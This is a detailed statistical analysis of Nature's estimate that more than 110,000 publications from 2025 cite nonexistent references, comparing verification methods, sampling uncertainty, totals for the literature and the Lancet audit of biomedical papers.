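2. Otherwise, search the web for the publication.
3. If the search finds nothing, look in the archive of the journal that the reference names.

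A reference that fails every step is invalid. If the reporters couldn't search the journal's archive, the reference stayed undecided.

The journal's archive gives the strongest evidence because each issue has a fixed list of contents, while a web search can miss a real article that no search engine has indexed. If a different article occupies the volume and pages given in a reference, the cited article isn't where it should be. Jessica Waite, the hospital librarian who found 12 nonexistent references in the article on bowel surgery, started with two recent references that a colleague couldn't find. She checked the journal issues given for them, found "completely different articles" there, and then searched for the rest of the list, according to Retraction Watch (2026).

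Other research teams have used similar procedures with extra safeguards. Linardon and colleagues, for example, searched for the authors and the title separately. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a study of computing-education papers, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) had a second reviewer repeat the search whenever the first found no credible record. Naddaf and Quill don't mention a second reviewer.

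The reporters confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of the 100 publications. In another 22, they found a genuine work for every suspect reference. The other 13 remained unclear.

Some of the 13 papers cited articles that had supposedly appeared in regional journals in languages other than English, which can be hard to search. Others had references with mismatched details that looked like plausible human errors. A wrong year, for example, can send a checker to the wrong volume. If all 13 papers contained an invalid reference, the total would be 78 instead of 65. Leaving them out was cautious, but it means the check works less well for research published outside the large English-language journals.

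### Four references put through the check

The table applies the procedure to the reference that Naddaf and Quill print as an example of one invented by AI, and to three that Morley found in published articles. Each result is based on what they report about that reference.

| Reference | Link or DOI | Web search | Journal archive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schleider and others, on single-session mental-health treatment | Leads nowhere | Not found | Not found | Invalid |
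| Zhang and others, on thyroid nodules | Leads to a different article | Not found | Not found | Invalid |
| Miranda and others, on light therapy for sensitive teeth | Wrong | Found | Not needed | Genuine |
| Gofflot and others, on fat cells grown from stem cells | Not stated | Found, under other authors | Not needed | Genuine, with the wrong authors |

Checking a DOI means comparing the page it leads to with the reference. The mismatch can be obvious. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes a November 2025 paper in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* in which five of the 17 references do not appear to exist. One of the five credits John Ioannidis, a well-known critic of research methods, with an article whose DOI leads to a study of bone death in rabbits' hips.

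The fat-cell reference passes *Nature*'s check, but it leaves out the paper's real first authors, Anne-Claire Guénantin, Nolwenn Briand and Émilie Capel. Morley objects to this type of error mainly because it unfairly gives the real authors' credit to other researchers.

### When a wrong reference becomes an invalid one

Naddaf and Quill don't say how many details could be wrong before the reporters stopped treating a reference as a mistaken citation of a real work. Other researchers have had to make the same distinction, and their rules give different answers for the fat-cell reference.

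Linardon and colleagues called a reference genuine if a real publication closely matched both its title and its authors. Read strictly, that definition makes the fat-cell reference fabricated. Denny and colleagues would call it hallucinated because it contains verifiably false information. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, examined papers from four supercomputing conferences and separately counted references in which more than half of the authors were wrong. That count would include the fat-cell reference. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, an analysis of 56,381 papers on machine learning and computer security, compared only titles, so the reference would pass their check.

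The choice of rule can change the total considerably. Of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues judged hallucinated, 13 had no corresponding publication. The other 17 each combined a real title with false details, including at least some invented authors. Counting only works that don't exist, as *Nature* set out to do, would have reduced the total to 13. *Nature*'s count of 65 publications may likewise leave out those in which a language model corrupted a reference to a real work.

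Reworded titles are another difficulty. Bienz and colleagues sometimes found a real paper by the listed authors at the listed location, but with a differently worded title that meant the same thing. They called this a "rephrased title", and they called a reference "fully mysterious" if its location didn't exist or held an unrelated paper. They included both types in their headline count. For a rephrased title, a reporter following *Nature*'s flowchart would find the real paper in the journal's archive and have to decide whether the author had meant to cite it.

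A reference can also look wrong because it was corrupted after the author submitted it. When Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the record, the most common explanation, in 229 cases, was a discrepancy between the publisher's database and the printed paper. In one case, the name Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar". *Nature*'s analysis took some of its reference lists from Crossref, where similar errors could occur. These errors probably produced few false cases among the 65, because a person searching for a paper can usually find it despite a garbled name. They are more likely to have moved some publications up the software's ranking.

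### The altered reference to Cabanac's preprint

The reference that alerted Guillaume Cabanac is harder to classify than any of the four in the table. It appeared in *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (Duane, Ashley and Larkin, 2026), which the *International Dental Journal* published in January 2026. The reference lists Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov as authors, 2021 as the year, "Tortured phrases: a dubious writing style emerging in science" as the title, and *Nature* as the journal.

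Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov did write *Tortured phrases* (2021), which reported on strange wording in scientific papers, mainly in computer science. But they posted it as a preprint and never formally published it in *Nature* or anywhere else. The reference also lacks the subtitle, and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint.

The flowchart would class this reference as genuine, because a web search finds the preprint even though the DOI fails. Yet Naddaf and Quill open their feature with it as an example of hallucination and later call it "the invalid reference". Both classifications are defensible, because the cited work could be taken to be a *Nature* article with that title, which doesn't exist, or the preprint by Cabanac and his co-authors, which exists but is cited with the wrong journal and DOI.

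The flowchart and the printed definition, a publication that "did not seem to exist", both fit the second description better. But if the reporters judged the 100 publications as they judged the dental paper, a few of the 65 may cite real works with badly altered details. The dental paper was probably not in the sample, which covered 2025.

Software has trouble with this reference too. Xu and colleagues' program accepted a match when two titles were more than 90% similar, as measured by single-character changes. The preprint's full title has about 120 characters, and the missing subtitle accounts for half of them, so the full and shortened titles are only roughly 50% similar. Unless a database listed the short version, the program would flag the reference, and a person would have to check it and recognize the missing subtitle as a common, harmless omission.

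The journal corrected the reference in March 2026 to cite the preprint, so readers can now find the source. But the preprint is about strange wording in computer science, and it doesn't seem to be evidence for the sentence it was originally cited to support. That sentence warned that ChatGPT may overlook less-cited environmental data or give biased results because of ranking algorithms and access restrictions. *Nature*'s check couldn't have caught this mismatch, because it tested only whether the cited works existed.

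An earlier dispute shows that telling fabricated references from mistakes can depend on access to a paper's drafts. A March 2024 paper on a disease of deer in *Environment and Planning E*, a Sage journal, cited several works that the wildlife ecologist Bret Collier couldn't find, including one dated 2026. Collier called some of the references "obviously manufactured". The journal's editor, Krithika Srinivasan, investigated and concluded that none was fabricated "in the sense of being made up or false". According to Retraction Watch's *Journal taking ‘corrective actions’ after learning author used ChatGPT to update references* (2024), Srinivasan found that the original manuscript had correct references and that one author had garbled them by using ChatGPT to insert the reference list.

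Collier had only the published reference list to work from, as did *Nature*'s reporters for their 100 publications. A reader who sees only the list can't tell a reference that a chatbot invented from a real one that it altered too much to be recognized.

### Whether AI invented the references

The flowchart has no step for determining who or what produced a reference. If a journal never published a cited article, the cause could be a chatbot, a paper mill, a copying error or a deliberate lie. The reporters' ideas about cause may still have affected some borderline decisions, because mismatches that looked like plausible human errors helped keep publications in the unclear group.

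Direct evidence of AI use is rare. Bienz and colleagues found one reference, to a real work, whose web address ended with a tag naming ChatGPT as the source of the link. The citing paper declared AI use only for grammar. Other evidence comes from authors' explanations after someone complains, such as Brett Duane's over the reference to Cabanac's work. Marie Atallah, who wrote the article on bowel surgery, told Retraction Watch that hallucinated sources had got into the drafts as they went through various tools, including AI. Mohammad Abdollahi, the last author of the *DARU* paper and the journal's editor-in-chief, said that two co-authors had used ChatGPT to make sure the references had no mistakes, and that this had "caused issues".

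The argument that AI produced the invalid references in the 65 publications is indirect. In experiments, language models often invent plausible articles and attribute them to real researchers and well-known journals, and Grounded AI looked for errors like those. Morley adds that the problems in 2025 publications differ from the ones his team saw before language models became common, which he takes as a sign that AI is a leading cause. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science is more cautious because human and machine errors often overlap.

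The error patterns in the confirmed cases are weaker evidence of AI use than they seem, because publications reached the top 100 partly for having errors that resembled AI's. In an invented example, the whole sample contains 80 publications with invalid references made by AI and 40 with invalid references caused by human carelessness. If the ranking put 60 of the 80 in the top 100 but only five of the 40, the reporters would confirm 65 cases, 92% of them due to AI, although AI's true share in the sample was 67%.

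If the risk score works as intended, AI is probably responsible for most of the 65. The same can't be assumed of all the invalid references in the sample, let alone in the literature.

A better test would be to rank and check a similar sample from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The case that AI caused the invalid references would be very strong if only three or four of the top 100 publications from 2019 had them, and much weaker if 30 did. Naddaf and Quill report no such comparison. Morley's remark comes closest, but he gives no counts for the earlier years. Other researchers have estimated AI's share of invalid references by subtracting the error rate from before ChatGPT.

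### Nonexistent references before ChatGPT

People can spread a reference to a nonexistent paper without AI. The best-documented case began with Elsevier's instructions to authors, which illustrated the correct format with an invented 2010 article by Van der Geer and two co-authors, "The art of writing a scientific article". The journal named in the example doesn't exist either. By 2017, the article had almost 400 citations in Web of Science, a large citation database. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) describes how the statistician Pieter Kroonenberg discovered that the article was missing and the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing worked out why. Some authors had apparently written their papers in a template and left the example in, which Harzing blamed on "sloppy writing and sloppy quality control".

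Nearly 90% of the citations came from conference papers, and almost two-thirds of those were in Elsevier's Procedia series. Roughly 240 of the nearly 85,000 papers in the series, or about 0.3%, cited this single leftover example. About 40 more citations were in established journals. Under *Nature*'s procedure, a 2025 paper that made the same mistake would count as having an invalid reference, because a web search would find hundreds of reference lists containing the entry but no article.

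This was an extreme case in conference papers with weak quality control, so 0.3% isn't a background rate for all scholarship. But it shows that nonexistent works can appear in large numbers for mundane reasons. Tay lists other such reasons, including copying a reference without checking it, or confusing two similar papers and citing a blend of them. His own example, the nonexistent paper with 43 citations, is weaker evidence, because the citing papers that seem to predate ChatGPT come from such poor sources that he doubts their dates.

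Three of the computing studies looked at papers from both before and after ChatGPT's release. Bienz and colleagues found no mysterious citations in the 2021 proceedings of their four conferences and 38 in the 2025 proceedings. Denny and colleagues checked papers from 2021 onwards, and every hallucinated reference they confirmed was in a paper from 2025 or 2026. But their definition was meant to identify references made up by language models, so it might have excluded some nonexistent works that people had cited by mistake.

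Xu and colleagues found a higher baseline. In their hand-checked results, an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid citation, compared with 1.61% in 2025. If human error caused all the earlier cases and continued at the same rate, it would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. But researchers already had ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, so the rate from human error was probably lower than 0.89%.

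Bienz and colleagues' results also suggest a lower rate. Their 2025 proceedings contained 353 papers. If the 2021 proceedings were about the same size, a rate of 0.89% would have produced about three affected papers, and there would be only about a 4% chance of finding none. This comparison is rough because the fields and methods differ. Still, all three studies found that the problem was worse in 2025 than before. Language models explain such a sudden increase more easily than leftover templates and careless copying do.

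AI may also be responsible for some invalid references that a person copied in good faith. Bienz and colleagues point out that once an invented reference has a record in Google Scholar, which researchers normally trust, an author may copy it from there. An author who cites an AI-invented reference this way may never have used AI.

### What the publishers did

All five publishers told *Nature* that they check references during screening and editing, and that they intended to investigate the publications the analysis had flagged. Taylor & Francis said its ethics team was already looking into some of them. The publishers made these statements before the feature appeared, so they describe plans rather than results. The printed feature doesn't list the 65 publications, so outsiders will find it difficult to match later corrections or retractions to them.

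Publishers' responses to other publications have been mixed. *DARU* added an editor's note to its paper within a week of publication, saying that it would act after an investigation. Springer Nature was still investigating the bowel-surgery article when Retraction Watch reported on it in March 2026. Naddaf and Quill mention several papers and books that publishers had retracted over the previous year because of hallucinated citations. But Retraction Watch reports that by February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with fabricated references in the Lancet audit. Those papers were a different set from *Nature*'s, and some had been published only a few weeks earlier.

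Editors and researchers disagree about the right remedy. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, argue for retracting any paper that contains a hallucinated reference, because its authors are responsible for everything in it. Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, prefers a correction when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, says the publisher has corrected papers whose authors could document what went wrong, such as an error in a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper was reliable. He says such references more often reflect wider problems with the content.

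A bad reference is easiest to correct when it corresponds to a real source, as in the dental paper. If the work never existed, the author has to find new support for a claim that is already in print. Atallah said that the wrong draft had gone to the journal by accident, and sent Retraction Watch a replacement list of 21 sources. Its reporters could verify only four. Another list had 25 sources, all apparently real. Atallah said that the article's content and claims had not changed.

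## From 65 publications to more than 110,000

Naddaf and Quill give the inputs and the result of the final step but don't show the calculation. The figures fit a simple proportion:

affected publications = 65 ÷ sample size × 7,000,000

With a sample of exactly 4,000 publications, the rate is 1.63% and the result is 113,750. With 4,100, the rate is 1.59% and the result is about 111,000, which may be where the more precise version of the estimate came from. The result is above 110,000 only if the sample had at most 4,136 publications.

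This reconstruction treats the 7 million as exact, but any total between 6.5 and 7.5 million rounds to 7 million. With a sample of 4,100, the ends of that range give estimates of 103,000 and 119,000. The calculations below use 4,100 and 7 million unless otherwise noted. At those values, each publication in the sample represents about 1,700 in the literature, so each case that the reporters missed or wrongly confirmed changes the estimate by about 1,700.

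### Sampling error

If Grounded AI had drawn a different 4,100 publications in the same way, the reporters would probably have found more or fewer than 65 cases. A count of this size typically varies by about 8 (roughly the square root of 65) from one random sample to the next.

A 95% confidence interval turns this variation into a range for the true rate. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval, a version that works well for rare events, has these limits:

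(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (65/4,100), n is the sample size, and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The limits are 1.25% and 2.02%, or about 87,000 and 141,000 of the 7 million publications. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is slightly lower, at 1.20% to 1.97%.

The Wilson formula assumes a simple random sample, but Grounded AI's sample wasn't one. Weighting the publishers by their output would make the interval somewhat wider. If one publisher had 40% of the output and the others 15% each, the weighted estimate would be about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 3,280, and its interval would be about 12% wider.

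The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It is based on the assumptions that exactly 65 publications in the sample were affected and that the sample represents the whole literature. An error in either assumption could change the estimate by more than the width of the interval.

### Undecided and unchecked publications

The 65 publications don't include 13 that the manual check left unclear. Counting all 13 would raise the estimate to about 133,000. Of the publications the reporters could settle, 65 had an invalid reference and 22 didn't. If the unclear ones split in the same proportion, about ten would have an invalid reference, and the estimate would be about 128,000.

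Checking only the top 100 publications by hand creates a larger uncertainty. Veracity had assigned some risk to a few hundred more, which nobody checked. If there were 300 of them and 10% had an invalid reference, the total in the sample would rise from 65 to 95, and the estimate would be about 162,000. If the proportion were 65%, as in the top 100, the total would be 260 and the estimate about 444,000. Both percentages are only illustrations.

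Evidence from computing conferences suggests that the first is much closer to the truth. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Their software looked up the titles of cited papers and flagged any it couldn't match, which left 2,950 papers with at least one flagged reference. The researchers then checked each paper's flagged references, stopping if they found a nonexistent work.

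Papers with more flagged references were more likely to have a nonexistent one. Of the 168 papers with three or more flags, 96 (57%) did, compared with 76 of the 526 papers with two flags (14%) and 123 of the 2,256 with one (5%). Most single flags came from trouble reading the PDF or matching the title.

The group with two flags was about three times as large as the group above it, so it would correspond to 300 unchecked publications, compared with the 100 that the reporters checked. If 14% of those 300 had invalid references, they would add 43 cases and bring the estimate to about 184,000.

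Denny and colleagues also found that, beyond the obvious cases, most flags were false alarms. They confirmed 30 of 464 suspect references in computing-education papers as hallucinated, or about 6%. That percentage is for individual references, so it can't be applied directly to publications.

But the lower-ranked papers can still include many affected ones because there are so many of them. In the study by Sakai and colleagues, two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flagged references. *Nature*'s reporters checked about the top 2.4% of their sample. If Sakai's team had ranked papers by the number of flags and checked the same share, they would have found only about 46% of the cases they eventually confirmed. If the reporters also found 46% of the affected publications in their sample, the total would be about 142.

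That comparison probably exaggerates the number missed. Sakai's software counted unmatched titles, while Veracity's ranking also depended on how serious each error was and how typical it was of AI. Veracity's ranking seems to have worked better near the top, since the reporters confirmed 65% of the publications they checked, compared with about 31% in the equivalent part of Sakai's list.

| Assumption | Affected publications in the sample | Rate | Estimate for 7 million |
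|---|---|---|---|
| Only the confirmed cases count | 65 | 1.59% | 111,000 |
| All 13 unclear cases count too | 78 | 1.90% | 133,000 |
| 10% of 300 unchecked publications are affected | 95 | 2.32% | 162,000 |
| 14% of 300 unchecked publications are affected | 108 | 2.63% | 184,000 |
| The top 100 contained 46% of all cases | 142 | 3.46% | 242,000 |
| 65% of 300 unchecked publications are affected | 260 | 6.34% | 444,000 |

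The last row is hard to believe. It would mean that the risk score had no value below the first 100, and that many authors had trusted a chatbot with their references. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) used changes in the use of words such as "crucial" and "additionally" to estimate that language models had contributed to the text of about 12% of articles in 2024. A rate of 6.34% would be more than half that. Gray's estimate isn't a strict upper limit, because use of language models probably grew in 2025 and an author can ask a chatbot for references without using it to write or edit the text.

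Morley's public claim of "hundreds of thousands" of affected papers is easier to defend. It requires at least 200,000, which corresponds to 118 publications in the sample, 53 more than the reporters confirmed. If all 13 unclear cases were bad, the other 40 would have to come from 300 unchecked publications, a rate of about 13%. That is close to the 14% in Sakai's middle group. Morley also defines a bad citation more broadly, so more papers would count. The claim may well be right, but the confirmed cases alone don't support it.

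None of these scenarios includes invalid references that Veracity did not detect. If 1% of the remaining 3,700 publications had one, that would add 37 cases to the sample and about 63,000 to the estimate.

### What the 7 million counts

*Nature*'s total covers journal papers, book chapters and conference papers. There is no definitive count of these because databases include different journals and define a publication differently. Other recent totals range from about 4.5 million to more than 10 million.

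The smallest total comes from STM, a trade association of academic publishers. Its *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures* reports that nearly 2 million articles were published in 2025 as gold open access, meaning the publisher made them free to read immediately. They were 44% of the world's journal articles, reviews and conference papers, which implies a total of about 4.5 million.

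Gray used Dimensions, a database run by Digital Science, and counted only articles, not conference papers, preprints, books or chapters. One estimate in the study is 731,471 articles, or 12.2% of the 2024 total, so the total was about 6.0 million. That total is larger than STM's even though it excludes conference papers. One likely reason is that Dimensions covers many open-access journals from Africa, Asia and Latin America that more selective databases omit.

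The largest totals come from Crossref. *The State of Papers, Retractions, and Preprints* (Saqr, 2025) found 10.12 million records with a 2024 publication date. Crossref's statistics page (Crossref, 2026) shows that publishers added 12.1 million records in 2025, including 10.3 million for current rather than older material. Neither count is limited to papers and chapters, because Crossref also registers preprints, datasets, peer reviews, and separate records for parts of a publication, such as figures.

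| Source of the total | What it includes | Year | Total | Estimate at a rate of 1.59% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | Journal articles, reviews and conference papers | 2025 | 4.5 million | 71,000 |
| Gray | Articles only | 2024 | 6.0 million | 95,000 |
| *Nature* | Journal papers, book chapters and conference papers | 2025 | 7 million | 111,000 |
| Saqr | All Crossref records | 2024 | 10.1 million | 160,000 |
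| Crossref | All current records added | 2025 | 10.3 million | 163,000 |

The last two estimates are for comparison only, because a rate measured in papers and chapters can't be applied to datasets and figures. A round total of 5 million, slightly above STM's, would give about 79,000.

An older copy of the statistics page allows a rough check of the 7 million. Between April 2024, the date of that copy (Crossref, 2024), and July 2026, journal records grew by 17.4 million and conference records by 1.6 million, or about 8.4 million a year together. About 15% of the records that publishers added in 2025 were for older material, and subtracting the same share leaves about 7.1 million a year. This is already as large as *Nature*'s total, before adding any book chapters.

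So 7 million isn't a high figure for a broad count. But if Grounded AI excluded publications without a reference list from the sample, the total should exclude them too.

The statistics page also shows that, in April 2024, publishers had deposited references for 64.7 million of the registry's 157.7 million records, or 41%. That percentage is a poor guide to how many 2025 papers have no references, because it covers decades of older material and types of record that never have any, and because publishers don't deposit every list. But if even 10% of the 7 million had no references and the sample included no such items, the rate would apply to 6.3 million publications, and the estimate would fall to about 100,000.

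### Publishers outside the sample

The calculation applies the rate found at the five sampled publishers to all other publishers' output. Those five probably produced less than half of the 7 million publications. Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature 2025 Annual Report highlights open access growth and AI investment* gives Springer Nature's output as 539,000 primary research articles. Crossref's figures suggest about 1.4 million records a year for Elsevier, 0.4 million for Wiley and less than 0.1 million for Sage. The five would reach half of the total only if Taylor & Francis's output and Springer Nature's book chapters added roughly another million.

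The rate at other publishers could affect the estimate more than sampling error does. Suppose the five publishers produced 40% of the literature. If the rate elsewhere were twice theirs, the estimate would be about 178,000, and if it were half theirs, about 78,000.

Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science thinks the true number is almost certainly higher than *Nature*'s estimate, because smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking references and researchers in some fields, particularly computer science, use AI more than most.

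Some evidence suggests that publishers differ in how they screen references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with worrying references to their authors, and that it usually rejects a submission if more than a small proportion of its references are worrying. PLOS, a non-profit publisher outside the sample, was still "exploring options for system-wide reference integrity screening". Both publishers were describing their own policies, so we can't tell from these statements how many bad references each one lets through.

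The Lancet audit's figures are more informative. According to its website, one publisher had a fabrication rate more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals in the dataset. Maxim Topaz told Retraction Watch that the problem was concentrated "disproportionately among large open access journals and publishers". He wouldn't name them, because a fair comparison has to allow for the number and type of papers each publishes. If Topaz is right, *Nature*'s rate could be too low for the rest of the literature, since the sample excluded publishers that specialise in open-access journals. But the pattern doesn't fit Weber-Boer's explanation very well, because that explanation was about small publishers.

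Less prestigious journals also don't always have more invented references. Zhao and colleagues divided the biomedical journals in PubMed Central into ten groups according to the impact of their papers. The share of references that don't exist was markedly higher in the lowest group and markedly lower in the highest. In the eight groups between, it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend. Typical journals from other publishers may therefore be no worse than those from the five. But the archive gives little information about small journals in other subjects or journals that publish in languages other than English.

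Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of nonexistent references in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields, which supports Weber-Boer's point about computer science. On arXiv, a large preprint server, subfields with higher estimated use of language models also tended to have higher rates of nonexistent references, with a correlation of 0.44.

Counts from individual conferences fall on both sides of *Nature*'s 1.59%. Sakai and colleagues found nonexistent references in 2.59% of the 2025 papers they examined. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI-detection company GPTZero had examined more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found invented references in at least 53, or about 1.3%.

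Computing is also too small a part of scholarship to change the total much by itself. Both groups of conferences publish their own proceedings, so the sample didn't include them. Even if such papers made up a tenth of the 7 million, which is surely too many, replacing *Nature*'s rate with 2.59% for that tenth would add only about 7,000 publications to the estimate. Weak checking across many fields would have a far larger effect.

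### Submissions compared with publications

Joe Shockman of Grounded AI reports about ten times as many flagged references in submitted manuscripts as in published work. This may mean that journals keep most of the suspect references they receive from being published, but the ratio is hard to interpret without knowing whether it compares totals or averages per manuscript.

Springer Nature received 3.1 million submissions in 2025, nearly six for each research article it published, according to Knowledgespeak. If the average submission had as many flagged references as the average publication, submissions would still have almost six times as many in total. If they had ten times as many in total, the average submission would have about 1.7 times as many as the average publication. This comparison is rough because authors often send a rejected manuscript to another journal, and some submissions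 may not have been primary research.

If Shockman's ratio is an average per manuscript, the difference between accepted and rejected manuscripts must be much larger. If one submission in six is accepted and no references are corrected before publication, rejected manuscripts would need to average about twelve times as many flagged references as accepted ones.

Zhao and colleagues found a smaller difference when they compared 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected with accepted ones. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they presumably rejected these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany invented references. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references were in manuscripts that arXiv accepted,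 mainly because it accepts most submissions.

Journals are more selective than arXiv, but they don't seem to correct many references in the papers they accept. The same researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints from the server bioRxiv that had unmatched references. The published versions kept 85.3% of the preprints' hallucinated references. Most of the difference between submissions and publications therefore probably comes from journals rejecting whole manuscripts.

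*Nature*'s sample consisted of work that had already passed review, so a high rate in submissions is not evidence that *Nature* undercounted publications. The rate could still matter indirectly, because an author whose manuscript is rejected can send it elsewhere with the same references, and a journal that checks less may accept it. Rejections by the five large publishers could therefore raise the rate among the publishers that nobody sampled, which would support Weber-Boer's view. Neither Shockman's ratio nor the arXiv data shows how often this happens.

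### What could make the estimate too high

Some of the 65 could be mistakes, most likely in the cases Morley warns about, where a title has been translated or a journal is hard to obtain.

If seven of the 65 confirmations were wrong, the count would fall to 58 and the estimate to about 99,000. That many mistakes seems unlikely, because the reporters put publications in the unclear group when they couldn't search the journal's archive. A few mistakes are plausible, particularly if the reporters treated badly altered references to real works as invalid.

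The reporters probably missed more affected publications than they wrongly confirmed, given that 13 cases were unclear and nobody checked a few hundred others. The figure of 110,000 might still be too high, more because of uncertainty about the size of the literature than because of wrong confirmations. If the appropriate total were 5 million publications, the sample would have to contain about 91 affected publications to support "more than 110,000", 26 more than the reporters confirmed. Half of those 26 could come from the 13 unclear cases, and the other 13 could come from 300 unchecked publications if a little over 4% of them were affected.

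## The Lancet audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers

On 7 May 2026, five weeks after *Nature*'s estimate appeared, *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues. They found that one in 458 biomedical papers from 2025 had a fabricated reference, meaning a reference whose title matches no existing publication. That is 0.22%, about a seventh of *Nature*'s 1.59%. At the lower rate, about 15,000 of 7 million publications would be affected, instead of 111,000.

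In *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, a Chinese-language interview, Topaz told Lin Zichen (2026) that the project began after he nearly published an invented reference himself. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked the references because he knew that chatbots invent them. He missed a fake one, which the journal's editor queried.

### From 125.6 million references to 4,046

The team took its papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, covering January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Software extracted the references from structured text files and kept those with a PubMed identifier (PMID), the number given to each article in the biomedical index PubMed. That left 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references. Badalova and Mayr write that the team also kept references that had only a DOI. But HealthDay (2026) reports that the team excluded the 23% without a PMID, and Practical Neurology's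 *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists that exclusion among the audit's limitations. The PMID account is more specific and probably right.

The remaining references went through three steps:

1. Software retrieved the PubMed and Crossref record for the identifier and measured how closely its text matched the reference.
2. A series of filters, including a language model, set aside mismatches due to formatting, such as an informally abbreviated title.
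3. Software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works.

If none of the four databases had the title, the team classed the reference as fabricated. If the title existed but the identifier belonged to something else, they called it a reference error. A chatbot made this kind of error in a later experiment by Topaz and colleagues, when it gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PMID of an orthodontics paper.

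The filters were necessary because there were so many references. If the software had wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000, it would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabricated references the team reported. Topaz told Lin that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. He also told ThePrint, in *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), that the core of the method was "a binary check against four databases" and not a judgment by AI. By that description, the language model could wrongly clear a fabricated reference but couldn't by itself flag a genuine one as fabricated.

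### Sixfold, tenfold or twelvefold

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. The share of affected papers rose steeply:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 0.04% |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 0.22% |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 0.36% |

The team also counted fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The rate rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. This rise is the source of the often-repeated "twelvefold" figure, which some reports apply to the wrong measure. The Slop News (2026), an AI-run news site, reports that affected publications were 12 times more common in 2025 than in 2023, but their share rose about sixfold. Particle.news' *Lancet Audit* (2026) describes the change from one in 2,828 to one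 in 277 as more than twelvefold, but it is about tenfold.

The fabrication rate was 57% higher for review articles than for other papers (16.7 versus 10.6 per 10,000), according to CIDRAP. These figures probably count affected papers, although Topaz's interview with Lin presents them as counts of references. The whole audit found 11.4 affected papers per 10,000, which is consistent with these rates if about one paper in eight was a review. It also found 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, but the two rates could average 16.4 only if nearly every paper were a review. Topaz suggests that reviews are vulnerable because they have long reference lists and because authors often use AI to summarize a large literature.

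Most affected papers (2,564) had one or two fabricated references, and 246 had three or more. In a 2025 paper on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were fabricated. The fabricated references fitted the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists as authors, and were dated 2023 or 2024. In another case, involving a surgical journal, two people were core co-authors of 11 papers that together contained 15 fabricated references. The papers' subjects ranged from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. The team considered this pattern consistent with a paper mill.

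Topaz's team did not determine what caused the fabrications overall. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, which they attribute to language models becoming widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. But a paper submitted soon after ChatGPT's release would have been published by about the middle of 2023, so the delay can explain an increase a year later only if many authors didn't start using chatbots for references until late 2023 or 2024. Zhao and colleagues, who also found the steepest rise from mid-2024, suggest that chatbots' new search and research functions may have encouraged this use. Topaz's team also mentions more paper-mill activity and changes in which journals the archive indexes as possible factors.

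### Precision and kappa

Three reviewers checked 500 entries by hand to validate the software and found that its precision was 91%. If that rate holds for all 4,046 references, about 3,700 were fabricated and about 360 were false alarms. Allowing for sampling error, the precision is between roughly 88% and 93%.

The Slop News instead reports that the reviewers confirmed the finding "in roughly seven out of ten cases", which would mean about 1,200 false alarms. That figure appears to come from another number in the validation, a kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures how much reviewers agree with each other beyond what chance would produce:

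κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much reviewers agree beyond chance, not the percentage of items they confirmed. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers sorted 157 chatbot citations into categories and gave the same answer for 80.9% of them. Kappa was lower, at 0.702, because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which works out to about 36% of the citations.

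When nearly all the items belong in one category, chance agreement is much higher. If two reviewers each judged 91% of the flagged references to be fabricated, they would agree on about 84% of the references by chance (0.91² + 0.09²). A kappa of 0.71 would then correspond to actual agreement of about 95%. So the audit's kappa is compatible with 91% precision and with reviewers who seldom disagreed.

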